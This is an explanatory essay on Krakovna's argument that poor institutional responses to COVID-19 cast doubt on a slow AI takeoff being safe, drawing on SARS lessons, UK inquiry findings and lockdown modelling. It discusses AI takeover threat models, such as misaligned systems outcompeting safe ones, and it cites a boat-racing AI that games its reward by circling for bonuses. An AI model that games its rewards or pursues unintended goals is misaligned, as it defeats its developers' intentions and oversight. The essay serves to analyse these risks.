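# Krakovna on what the COVID-19 response implies for a slow AI takeoff

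## What Krakovna's post argues

AI safety researchers use the word "takeoff" for the transition from AI with limited effects to AI that transforms the world. They have long disputed how fast it will happen, because the speed affects how much time people would have to notice and correct mistakes. Many of them think a gradual takeoff would be safer. In mid-2020, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, questioned that view in a short post titled *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. In the post, which she labelled "fairly speculative", she argued that the pandemic had given governments and other institutions much the same advantages that people expect from a gradual takeoff, and that most institutions had wasted them.

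### Slow and fast takeoff

Krakovna uses the definition of a slow takeoff that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave in a 2018 essay. Under this definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, very powerful AI appears suddenly, with little transformative change beforehand.

Even a "slow" takeoff would bring far faster economic growth than any in living memory. For the world economy to double in four years, it would have to grow about 19% a year, and doubling in one year would require 100% growth. It now grows about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it in more than twenty years.

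The test shows whether the world passes through an intermediate stage on the way to explosive growth. If the annual growth rate starts at 3% and doubles every year, growth of 6, 12, 24 and 48% compounds to about 118% over four years. Output therefore doubles before growth reaches 100% in any single year, and the takeoff is slow. If growth instead stays at 3% for some years, jumps to 30%, and then jumps to 300% the next year, output rises only 42% in the four years before the last jump. That takeoff is fast, even though there was a year's warning.

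Christiano expects a slow takeoff because, he argues, people can usually build a worse version of a thing before a good one, and a somewhat worse version of very powerful AI would already change the world a great deal. He grants that nuclear weapons are a large exception. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent defender of the fast view, expects growth to stay at an ordinary 5% or so until a superintelligent system ends human life almost at once. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of their dispute, puts Christiano's odds of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

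AI Impacts lists Christiano's test alongside a scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls a takeoff "slow" if it lasts decades or centuries, "moderate" if it lasts months or years, and "fast" if it lasts minutes to days. Many takeoffs that Christiano calls slow would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. This difference matters later, because Krakovna came to speak of a "medium" takeoff.

No takeoff has begun by the output test. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the IMF expects growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025. The IMF also considered a scenario in which AI investment pays off well and productivity rises sooner. World output in 2029 is only 0.6% above the baseline in that scenario, according to *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (中国证券报 [*China Securities Journal*], 2026). A single year of 19% growth would put output about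 15% above the baseline.

Output may be a late signal, though. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to affect total output. The statistics would then show a fast takeoff even though the technology had taken off slowly. Christiano replied with a small model in which AI substitutes perfectly for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, AI output runs roughly 1, 4, 11, 33, 100, 300. The total first doubles within one year at the last step, from 200 to 400. Over the four years before that, it rises from 101 to 200, just short of doubling, and any ordinary growth in human output would close the gap. Tripling is therefore about the borderline, with slower growth in AI output giving a slow takeoff and faster growth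 a fast one.

Christiano thought AI output was growing faster than that, but he expected several things to limit the pace, including the time it takes to build computers and the extra value people and machines produce when they work together. He put the probability of a fast takeoff at 40 to 50%, up from 30% when he wrote his essay, with nearly all of it on cases close to the border between slow and fast.

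Krakovna's argument can hold despite much of this uncertainty. It depends on weaker systems coming first, providing evidence of what can go wrong, and leaving institutions time to react. A takeoff slightly faster than Christiano's threshold could still meet these conditions, although a government that waited for the growth figures would learn of the takeoff very late.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

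1. A slow takeoff is safer than a fast one because it lets institutions learn from experience with weaker AI, act on warning signs, and agree in time that there is a serious problem.
2. COVID-19 offered institutions all three of these chances.
3. Most institutions used none of them well.
4. Institutions that failed in this way with a pandemic will probably fail in the same way with AI, unless they improve.
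5. So we should not expect a slow takeoff to have a good outcome by default "unless our institutions improve".

Krakovna compared each of the three chances to part of the COVID-19 response. Governments had dealt with SARS, an earlier coronavirus, but did not apply its lessons to a virus with somewhat different properties. General AI, which she defined as AI that matches people across most kinds of task, may likewise differ from weaker AI in ways that stop earlier remedies from working. Western governments had at least a month of warning while the virus spread in China, and most did not use it.

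Her third parallel is the difficulty of agreeing that there is a problem. Consensus on COVID-19 came so late that anyone who wanted to act in time had to act without it and risk looking foolish. Krakovna expected the same with AI, where people who urge early action seem to be panicking while those who dismiss the danger seem prudent. People may also keep deciding that each new advance is not real AI. She therefore expected the "no fire alarm" hypothesis to hold even in a slow takeoff, meaning that there may be no moment before general AI arrives when everyone accepts that it matters.

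The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Krakovna left largely implicit. She supports it by arguing that the pandemic was the easier test. Experts had warned of a coronavirus outbreak for years, people broadly accepted that pandemics are dangerous, the harm was tangible, and stocking up on medical supplies was cheap. The risk from general AI is harder to see and less well understood. If institutions neglect cheap precautions against a familiar danger, it would be odd to count on them to take costly precautions against an unfamiliar one. This inference is reasonable if the two tasks require the same abilities. It is weaker if AI is easier in some other respect, for instance if institutions have years to decide instead of the weeks they had in the pandemic.

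Yudkowsky, who rejects the slow-takeoff picture altogether, drew a similar lesson in 2021, arguing that alarm by itself achieves very little. Christiano had written that very powerful AI would emerge in a world where strange things were already happening and everyone was probably alarmed. Yudkowsky answered that the world was alarmed about COVID-19 too, but had not taken the measures one might expect. He said that the American drug regulator still worked slowly, and that rich countries that had mostly secured their own vaccines did not rush to build more factories.

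Krakovna allowed that the rapid technological change of a slow takeoff might replace institutions that cannot adapt with more competent ones. But she thought it could equally produce growing chaos, in which old institutions fail and nobody builds better ones quickly enough. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, was more pessimistic in the comments. He expected AI risk to become a partisan matter, with dangerous systems finding human "allies" who would help block an effective response. He thought better institutions would then require deep reform of democratic politics, and reasoned that if easy reforms existed, someone would already have made them. Krakovna agreed that improving institutions is very hard. She replied that a slow takeoff would at least provide a new tool for doing so, powerful but not fully general AI, though she could not say how well it would work.

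The post ends on a stronger claim than step 5. Krakovna wrote that without more competent institutions in place by the time general AI arrives, it was "not clear to me" that a slow takeoff "would be much safer" than a fast one. The pandemic supports only part of this claim, because some benefits of a slow takeoff do not depend on governments. Engineers who move in small steps can study each system before building a stronger one, and they may catch a dangerous flaw while it is still harmless. Even if institutions would waste the extra time, that time is worth little only if these technical benefits are small or a slow takeoff has drawbacks that offset them.

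Christiano's essay grants that a slow takeoff is not necessarily easier to manage, since it requires large-scale coordination. One commenter argued that it might be worse. In a fast takeoff, the first powerful AI could gain a decisive lead, and if its makers had got its goals right, that lead would protect everyone. In a slow one, AI systems with the intended goals would have only a small head start over misaligned ones, which pursue goals their makers did not intend. Making AI safe probably also reduces its performance, which might give the misaligned systems a competitive advantage. Institutions would have to prevent those systems or shut them down quickly, and keep doing so until the safe ones had pulled ahead. If the commenter is right, a slow takeoff needs competent institutions more than a fast one does, and Krakovna's comparison seems much less surprising.

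### Was the pandemic more like a fast takeoff?

Matthew Barnett, another commenter, objected to step 2. He thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff than a slow one, because the virus had been dormant until early 2020 and then was suddenly everywhere. In a fast takeoff, a very powerful AI would likewise appear suddenly after a long period in which AI had hardly mattered. A slow takeoff is defined by a gradual rise in what AI systems can do, all over the world. If Barnett is right, the failures of 2020 show how institutions handle surprises, and a slow takeoff would not be a surprise.

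A commenter named Ben replied that the institutions were to blame for being surprised. SARS, swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had all come within the previous two decades, and public figures such as Bill Gates had been warning about pandemics, yet most Western countries failed to take basic precautions. He said the comparison with a fast takeoff would work best in a world that had never seen this sort of pandemic.

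Krakovna agreed with Ben, but she also partly agreed with Barnett. She had started her draft with a "medium" takeoff in mind, one lasting months, and later decided that a slow takeoff fit better. She now considered the world's readiness for a coronavirus pandemic before 2020 to be evidence mainly about a slow takeoff, and the response of institutions during 2020, once the threat was apparent, to be evidence mainly about a medium one.

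The distinction seems right, but it leaves her with less evidence about a slow takeoff. Two of her most vivid examples, the wasted month and the late consensus, concern the response to the pandemic, so by her own rule they apply to a takeoff that lasts months. Her remaining evidence for the slow case comes from before 2020, when the lessons of SARS did not carry over and most governments did not buy pandemic supplies despite years of expert warnings. That evidence is relevant because it concerns what institutions do with years of notice and no emergency.

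Part of Barnett's objection still holds. Epidemics do not arrive in order of severity, and a government that had watched several fade could assume the next would too. Krakovna conceded that epidemics do not steadily get worse, but she thought international travel had made them more frequent and widespread, and that the possibility of laboratory escapes made a more dangerous virus more likely. AI systems in a slow takeoff would probably become more capable gradually, which she counted as a reason for optimism. She added that it was unclear whether the pandemic was a good analogy for a slow takeoff.

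### How far the evidence should move anyone

Wei Dai asked whether COVID-19 had changed Krakovna's overall assessment of AI risk. She called it a "minor update". She said the response to the pandemic had mildly surprised her, given what she already thought of institutional competence.

A worked example shows why a striking failure can justify only a small change of mind. The numbers are purely illustrative and are not Krakovna's. Suppose someone starts out 70% confident that institutions would fail in a slow takeoff. Suppose also that a response as poor as the one in 2020 had a 90% chance of happening if institutions are of the failing sort, and a 60% chance even if they are adequate, because pandemics are hard. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of failure is

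(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.63 / 0.81, or about 78%.

The poor response was only 1.5 times as likely if institutions were inadequate as if they were adequate, so it raises the estimated probability that they are inadequate by eight percentage points. If adequate institutions would have done that badly only 20% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.63 / 0.69, or about 91%.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 30% would end at about 39% on the first assumption and about 66% on the second. People in the thread started from very different estimates. Dai cited published estimates that put the risk of an AI catastrophe between 1 and 10%, while another commenter thought there was a roughly 75% chance that misaligned AI would end civilisation or do something comparable. Dai was already pessimistic about institutions before the pandemic, but he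 had not been able to picture clearly how they were likely to fail, and the pandemic mainly helped him by supplying that detail.

Much of the disagreement between Krakovna and her critics depends on how often adequate institutions would have handled COVID-19 as badly, though neither side gives a number. If the pandemic posed many problems that no one could have prepared for, adequate institutions would often have done as badly, and the response is weak evidence about how institutions would handle AI. If the necessary steps were cheap and well known in advance, adequate institutions would rarely have done as badly, and "minor update" looks too mild.

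## What SARS taught governments before COVID-19

SARS spread from southern China to many other countries in 2002 and 2003, giving governments a chance to learn which steps a later outbreak would require. Krakovna's first parallel is that governments failed to apply those lessons to COVID-19, and that people may likewise fail to apply lessons from weaker AI systems to general AI.

Krakovna used "weaker systems" to mean the increasingly general systems that people are likely to encounter before general AI. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised her post for a newsletter, described the worry as a failure to generalise from "narrow" AI to more general AI. Krakovna objected to "narrow", which refers to systems that handle a single kind of task, and Shah changed the online version to "weak" and "strong". The correction makes her claim more interesting, because it would be unsurprising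 if lessons from a chess program did not apply to general AI. SARS is a closer precedent for COVID-19, since both are caused by coronaviruses, and its lessons might reasonably have applied.

### How the two diseases differed

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna gives two examples of how COVID-19 differed from earlier epidemics: people without symptoms could pass it on, and it had "higher virulence". The first is right, but the second is wrong if virulence has its usual meaning of how severely a pathogen harms those it infects. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic, gives figures for COVID-19, SARS and MERS, another coronavirus disease, first identified in Saudi Arabia in 2012.

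| Disease | Cases worldwide | Deaths | Share who died | Widespread infection without symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 8,096 | 774 | 9.6% of cases | No |
| MERS | 2,519 | 866 | 34.3% of cases | Not at first, more reports later |
| COVID-19 | Over 90% of people | About 22 million | 0.67–1.18% of infections | Yes |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the COVID-19 figure includes undetected infections. This matters less for SARS, since few people had it without symptoms. Taken at face value, the figures mean that SARS was about 8 to 14 times as likely to kill an infected person. COVID-19 still killed about 28,000 times as many people, because it infected so many more.

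Krakovna may have meant that COVID-19 was more contagious, which would fit these totals. Her argument still holds after the correction, because it requires only that the new pathogen differ in a way that makes old remedies less effective, as silent spread does. Britain's Health Protection Agency concluded in 2005 that contact tracing, quarantine and isolation at home had been enough to control SARS, even without a rapid test. COVID-19 was less deadly to each patient but much harder to contain, because these measures need a great deal of testing to work well when people can spread a virus before or without feeling ill.

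### What Britain prepared for

British officials made nearly the mistake that Krakovna describes. They planned for emergencies using "reasonable worst-case scenarios", and in 2019 they had two for infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic that killed 820,000 people, and the other was an outbreak of a new disease, not influenza, that killed 200 and harmed another 2,000. They based the second on SARS and assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. They had no scenario in which a disease other than influenza spread as widely as influenza.

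Hallett calls the reliance on SARS a "significant error", because it implied that no new disease except influenza would spread well enough to cause a pandemic. The expert committee behind the scenario had warned in 2013 that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. Hallett argues that SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, but some government witnesses told the inquiry that COVID-19 was a "black swan", an event nobody could have foreseen. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, said it did not have the capacity to plan for many different pandemics.

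The influenza plan was not much use either. Britain's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, assumed that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible. Its planning figures implied up to 837,500 deaths in a population the size of Britain's in 2020, and it was mostly about coping with those deaths. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this approach was a much bigger error than preparing for the wrong virus. He had been responsible for the strategy since 2018, so he had an interest in blaming an approach he inherited, but his predecessor Jeremy Hunt also blamed it.

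But much of the inquiry's evidence concerns lessons that officials drew correctly and then did not use. A SARS exercise in June 2003 drew attention to contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and care homes. The same year Philip Mortimer, a former head of virology at the Public Health Laboratory Service, advised that the country needed more local laboratory capacity, contact tracers and isolation beds. In February 2016 officials simulated a MERS outbreak in England with 50 confirmed cases and 650 possible contacts. They discussed South Korea's quarantine of about 17,000 people in its 2015 outbreak and listed twelve actions. Two of these were to write a briefing paper on the South Korean experience and to compare the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody finished these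 two.

Influenza planning went much the same way, even though officials considered influenza the greatest risk. A large exercise in October 2016 showed that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. The government set up a board to improve them, but the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

The unused lessons would have helped against almost any respiratory virus, whether or not people without symptoms could spread it. This weakens Krakovna's explanation, at least for Britain, because the differences between SARS and COVID-19 cannot explain why nobody wrote a briefing paper, but it strengthens her broader case against institutions. If officials do not act on lessons they have already accepted, they could be unprepared for general AI even if it closely resembled earlier systems.

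Experience can also mislead governments. The 2009 swine flu pandemic was mild, with 457 officially recorded deaths in Britain, and Hallett concludes that it gave governments there a false sense of security. In the 2016 influenza exercise, participants relied on their memories of swine flu instead of consulting their plans. A series of minor, easily contained AI failures could likewise make institutions more complacent.

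### Places that did apply the lessons

In response to its MERS outbreak, South Korea added hospital beds and isolation rooms and built a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. It used them in January 2020 to find and isolate people with COVID-19. Taiwan had learned from SARS, and within a few days it could identify people who might have been exposed and order them into quarantine. It also restricted international travel early. Experts at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine say that experience of SARS and MERS also left Singapore, Japan and Hong Kong better prepared than Britain.

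Lessons from earlier coronaviruses could carry over despite the differences, because these governments had built abilities that work against many viruses, such as testing, tracing and isolation. Britain had wrongly predicted from SARS that the next new disease would be small. The epidemiologist David Heymann told the inquiry that East Asian governments believed they could stop a virus from spreading if they had the right infrastructure, whereas the British strategy assumed the opposite. A few exceptions do not refute Krakovna's claim, which was about most institutions, but they show that the failure was avoidable.

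A less encouraging reading of the contrast is that governments learn mainly from harm in their own countries. South Korea had been through a serious outbreak, while no one in Britain had died of SARS. If so, a slow takeoff will teach a government much only if early AI failures do real damage in its own country and are still mild enough to recover from. A handful of places cannot settle this, since they differ from Britain in many other ways.

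### Did preparedness scores predict outcomes?

The Global Health Security Index was designed to help identify which countries' institutions could handle an epidemic before one occurred. It scored countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and in 2019 the United States had the highest score. Many people in Britain and abroad also considered Britain one of the best-prepared countries in the world.

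In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, published in the *Lancet*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) examined whether such scores were related to results in 177 countries and territories between January 2020 and September 2021. They adjusted each country's estimated infection rate for conditions that governments cannot easily change, including season, altitude, population density and national income. They also adjusted the death rate among infected people for age and for health risks such as obesity and smoking. They then compared the adjusted figures with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society, one at a time. To limit false positives from running 28 tests, they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 28, to get about 0.0018.

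Neither the Global Health Security Index nor the World Health Organization's own evaluation of preparedness was associated with infections or deaths per infection, nor were their components. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all had low scores and low adjusted rates of infection and death. Singapore did well at preventing both infection and death. Taiwan kept infections low, but a high share of those infected died.

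The clearest association was between trust and lower infection rates. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least Denmark's level, which is at about the 75th percentile, would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9% (uncertainty range 5.7 to 17.8%). Doing the same for trust in other people would have reduced them by 40.3% (24.3 to 51.4%). Countries with less corruption also had fewer infections. Government effectiveness, a measure of how people perceive the quality of public services, had no significant association with either outcome.

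The study is too weak for that last result to show that competent government doesn't protect people. It compares whole countries, and Bollyky and colleagues say it was not designed to identify causes. It left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained. Rich countries also tend to have better-run governments, so adjusting for income may have removed some of the effect of good government.

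Poor data could also hide the benefits of preparation. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, found that better-prepared countries had more complete records of infections and deaths, so a simple comparison would make them look worse than they were. Bollyky and colleagues used models to correct for under-reporting, but the resulting estimates can be very uncertain. Their estimate for Afghanistan ranges from 507 to 1,111 infections per thousand people.

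Even with these doubts, the study suggests that it may be hard to tell whether institutions have become more competent, and Krakovna's conclusion depends on whether they do so before general AI arrives. Experts scored countries on their laboratories, plans and formal powers, but the scores did not predict which countries would do well. Bollyky and colleagues suggest that the scores left out the effects of poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. A government could do well on a similar assessment for AI and still fail for those reasons.

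The finding about trust applies less clearly to AI. In a pandemic, millions of people have to change their behaviour, and trust probably helps by making them more willing to. Only a few companies build the most powerful AI systems, so trust between those companies, their regulators and rival governments may matter more. The study did not measure that kind of trust.

### Were the problems new?

Shah accepted that the response to COVID-19 was worse than it could have been, but he doubted that institutions would fail in the same way with AI. One reason was that the pandemic brought many problems, such as disrupted supply chains, with which people had no recent experience. With AI, he expected the effects of misalignment to change dramatically as systems became more powerful but the underlying causes to stay much the same, so people could study those causes in weaker systems.

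The commenter Raemon found it extremely surprising that anyone would expect fewer new problems from AI, which has no precedent, than from a pandemic. Shah replied that he was comparing the pandemic with AI as it would look perhaps two years before the decisive system, when people would already have worked with fairly similar ones, rather than with AI as seen from the present. Raemon also argued that the worst failures over COVID-19, such as regulators obstructing testing, involved problems that people understood well. Shah conceded that this counted against his point about novelty, and edited his original comment to say that institutions had failed even at known problems, so novelty "doesn't really explain away our failure".

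Shah did not give up the point entirely. He guessed that in earlier epidemics a country short of masks could buy them from one without an epidemic, and that this no longer worked in 2020. Krakovna answered that a shortage of protective equipment was easy to predict. The British evidence favours her and Raemon, since officials had identified protective equipment as an issue in 2003. Shah has a better case with lockdowns. He mentioned how hard it was to decide what a stay-at-home order should cover, and no British exercise before 2020 had tested one.

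Another commenter questioned whether weaker systems would reveal all the causes of misalignment. For example, an AI might learn to value humans and then discover that the world consists of atoms, making it unclear how its values apply. Shah replied that this either would not be a problem or would show up in systems less general than people.

Shah added that much depends on what counts as having seen a problem before. In one well-known case, an AI rewarded for its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. A lesson about that game alone would prevent almost nothing, while the lesson that AI systems sometimes do not benefit people covers everything but gives no guidance on what to do. Shah did not know how to resolve this. The same difficulty arises with SARS. British planners drew a lesson from it about the size of the next outbreak,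 while Taiwan drew one about how to stop an outbreak. Experience with weaker AI will be useful only if people draw lessons at the right level of generality.

### Preventing failures in advance

Shah had two objections, one about how much time institutions would have and the other that Krakovna had compared the wrong things. Alignment researchers hope to prevent failures in powerful AI systems by learning from failures in weaker ones. The equivalent for COVID-19 would be steps that were worth taking before anyone knew about the virus, given what people knew then. Shah said he did not know enough epidemiology to say whether there were any.

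Krakovna replied that people can prevent some pandemics by reducing contact with wild animals that carry viruses and by improving laboratory safety. Shah agreed that such measures make pandemics less likely, but thought current technology could not eliminate pandemics. He narrowed his point, saying it was unclear whether the world had done especially badly at preventing pandemics from arising, given what it knew before COVID-19.

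He may be right on the narrower question. Hallett cites an estimate that about 750,000 undiscovered viruses in mammals and birds could infect people and cause epidemics, and no government could have guarded against all of them. His original question has a clearer answer, because laboratory capacity and contact tracers were worth having against an unknown virus, and experts had recommended both in 2003. Their value before the pandemic depends on how likely a pandemic seemed, but a briefing paper on South Korea would have been worth writing under almost any estimate of that likelihood.

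The objection identifies an advantage in managing the risks of AI. Unlike a new virus, which can emerge without anyone intending it, a powerful AI system exists only if someone builds it, and its makers can test it before releasing it. But this helps only if they find the dangerous flaws in time and are willing to hold the system back. Shah said he would be "pretty pessimistic" if safety depended instead on noticing failures in powerful AI and quickly mobilising institutions to deal with them.

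## How governments reacted from January to March 2020

Krakovna's claims about ignored warning signs and late consensus concern the first months of 2020. Two detailed official reviews of that period largely support her on the warning signs, although one widely quoted estimate of the harm caused by the delay is less certain than it first appeared.

### From the first reports to the lockdowns

Most of the dates below come from *COVID-19* (2021), a review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) requested the review in May 2020.

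| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan's health commission alerts the city's hospitals to pneumonia cases of unknown origin |
| 5 January 2020 | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | The genetic sequence of the virus becomes public |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts announce on television that the virus spreads from person to person |
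| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan, after 830 reported cases and 25 deaths |
| 30 January | WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 9–17 March | Italy, Spain and France order national lockdowns |
| 11 March | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic, with 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries |
| 16 March | Britain advises social distancing and household quarantine |
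| 23 March | Britain orders a lockdown |

Krakovna's estimate of "at least a month" of warning is cautious. Italy locked down seven weeks after the Chinese announcement of 20 January, and Britain nine weeks after it. The declaration of 30 January was the highest alert WHO could issue. Its expert committee said at the time that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts.

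### The lost month

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response called February 2020 "a lost month", in which governments could have curtailed the epidemic. It said most did not because they failed to appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because "wait and see" looked cheaper than acting while the danger was uncertain.

Governments had some reason to wait, because restrictions cause immediate and certain harm, and many outbreaks fade. The panel acknowledged that it was judging with hindsight decisions that people had made under great uncertainty. But a minority of governments acted on the same information, a handful of them before their first confirmed case. The panel found that countries that moved early fared much better. Such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of speed, but the early responses show that the warnings were clear enough for some governments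 to use.

The panel thought WHO was also slow. It could have told countries in early January to assume that the virus spread between people, and the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. Declaring an emergency then would have gained eight days, but most governments let much more time pass after the actual declaration.

Part of the problem was that officials looked for the virus mainly where they expected it. Early testing outside China covered people who had symptoms and had recently travelled from Wuhan, so it found cases linked to China. Britain had too little testing to see how far the virus had spread at home. It was not clear until 13 March that the true number of cases was several times higher than officials had thought. AI developers could be falsely reassured in the same way if they tested their systems only for the failures they expected.

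Hallett's *Module 2 Report* (November 2025), on political decisions in Britain, also calls February "a lost month". She found that the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew that the virus would infect up to 80% of the population in a reasonable worst case and that their system for testing and contact tracing was inadequate, yet they did not speed up their response. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) attributes this partly to misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that Britain was well prepared.

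The following autumn is in some ways stronger evidence against Krakovna's opponents than the spring, because governments could no longer claim to be surprised. They had better data, more testing and ample notice of a second wave, and most of them again acted too late. When the more contagious Alpha variant appeared, the UK's four governments kept planning to relax the rules for Christmas while cases rose quickly. Krakovna later added this episode to her own list of examples. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, the four governments had learned by the time of the Delta variant in spring 2021, after three lockdowns in England, and delayed reopening so that more people could be vaccinated first.

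Raemon's list of avoidable failures includes regulators obstructing testing, hospitals failing to start reusing protective equipment when a shortage was plainly coming, a three-week delay before lockdowns, journalists playing down the risk, and health agencies making misleading statements.

### What the delay cost

Hallett concluded that Britain should have locked down a week earlier, and that this would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) made this estimate in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. They fitted a model of the epidemic to data on deaths, hospital patients and test results, then reran it with different lockdown dates.

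| Timing of the lockdown | Estimated deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| One week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| Actual date | 48,600 | |
| One week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The range for the earlier lockdown implies that it would have saved about 10,000 to 33,000 lives. The model also implies that each week of delay added more deaths than the week before, because infections were growing exponentially. This is the main reason waiting was riskier than it seemed. Another week of delay would have added about 84,000 deaths.

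*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* uses a different model and estimates a larger benefit. If both the voluntary measures and the lockdown had come a week earlier, England would have had about 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June, and full lockdown could have lasted 35 days instead of 69.

The inquiry's summary stated that modelling had "established" the 48% figure. Humpherson (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, objected on behalf of Britain's statistics regulator that this wording overstated the certainty and that the summary misdescribed the estimate. Neil Ferguson, one of the modellers, had confirmed to the regulator that the model assumed both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown came a week earlier, so the 23,000 lives were not the effect of an earlier lockdown alone. Connah, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, conceded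 for the inquiry that "established" was too definitive. He said the finding about timing rested on all the evidence and still stood, and that the point about voluntary measures did not change the position.

The correction changes what the number means, but it makes the number more useful for Krakovna's purposes. She claimed that governments should have acted sooner on the warnings, and did not say that the action had to be a lockdown.

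Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, doubt that lockdowns were necessary to reverse the rise in cases. Governments impose a lockdown as a last resort, while cases are still rising, and cases must fall eventually. Cases would therefore rise before a lockdown and fall after it whether or not the lockdown caused the fall.

Wood and colleagues estimated when infections peaked by working backwards from daily deaths. People who died of COVID-19 typically died about three weeks after infection, with a known spread around that figure, so the researchers looked for the curve of past infections that best reproduced the deaths. In England this curve peaked before the lockdown of 23 March. A survey that asked a random sample of people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun gave a similar result. Wood and colleagues argue that Knock and colleagues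 missed the early peak because the latter's model allowed the trend in transmission to change only at selected policy dates. When Wood and Wit reran that model with a more flexible curve, and changed several of its assumed rates to match the published literature, it showed infections already falling before the lockdown.

If they are right, the lockdown itself saved fewer lives than people suppose, although they accept that it probably made infections fall faster. Their view also implies that milder steps, together with people's own caution, were enough to turn the epidemic around within days, which would strengthen the case for having taken such steps in early March. Hallett thought that earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

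Wood and colleagues would dispute that governments simply did too little. They estimate that Britain's measures cost £1 trillion or more and saved at most 3 million years of life. That is over £300,000 per year of life, more than ten times what the health service normally pays per year of life for a drug. A government can act too slowly at first and excessively later, and the delay makes the excess more likely because by then only drastic measures seem adequate.

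### Would a slow takeoff leave more time?

Rohin Shah accepted that the response to COVID-19 was probably too slow, but objected that a slow takeoff would allow more time. He noted that most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March. That delay may be disastrous when infections double every few days, but it would be more than fast enough in a slow takeoff, where he expected institutions to have several years for the relevant decisions. He cautioned, however, that a pandemic forces governments into a crisis mode in which they decide quickly, and AI might never do so. Warning signs might lead to some action, but not against the most extreme risks.

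Forecasts have since shifted away from his view, toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project, which regularly forecasts AI progress, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before that update, even the author who expected it soonest had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at only 50%. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster had already moved his median date for a lesser milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

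Under the November forecast, institutions had between two and fourteen months left, which is closer to Krakovna's "medium" takeoff than to Shah's several years. The forecast is one group's judgement, and the date could slip. It also doesn't quite refute Shah, since governments have had more than six years since he wrote. He may have been right that there would be years to decide, but too hopeful about how governments would use them. The forecast deadline can also move forward by a year or more between updates, which makes planning difficult in a way that the pandemic did not in the same form.

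Raemon expected several companies to have similar technology two years before the decisive change. He thought some would be as careful as New Zealand or Singapore had been with the virus, while others would lack the political will to slow down. In the pandemic, a careful country could protect its own people by closing its borders. But if one company's AI system could endanger everyone, the years that Shah counts on would help only if the least careful company also used them well.

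### Evidence of competence

Shah also offered a reply to people who list civilisation's failures and infer that it will fail with AI. Humanity had reduced deaths from COVID-19 to a fraction of what they could have been, so someone reasoning purely from the track record should expect humanity to avoid the worst effects of AI too, while still suffering some bad ones. Shah did not accept this reasoning himself.

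The number of lives the response saved is hard to estimate, because no one knows how many people would have died without it. Modellers initially predicted about 500,000 deaths in Britain with minimal precautions. Wood and colleagues subtract the recorded deaths from this figure to get an upper limit of 300,000 lives saved. They have some reason to call this an upper limit, since early models could be far too pessimistic. One predicted about 35,000 first-wave deaths in Sweden if the country relied on social distancing without a full lockdown. Sweden did roughly that and had fewer than 6,000 first-wave deaths.

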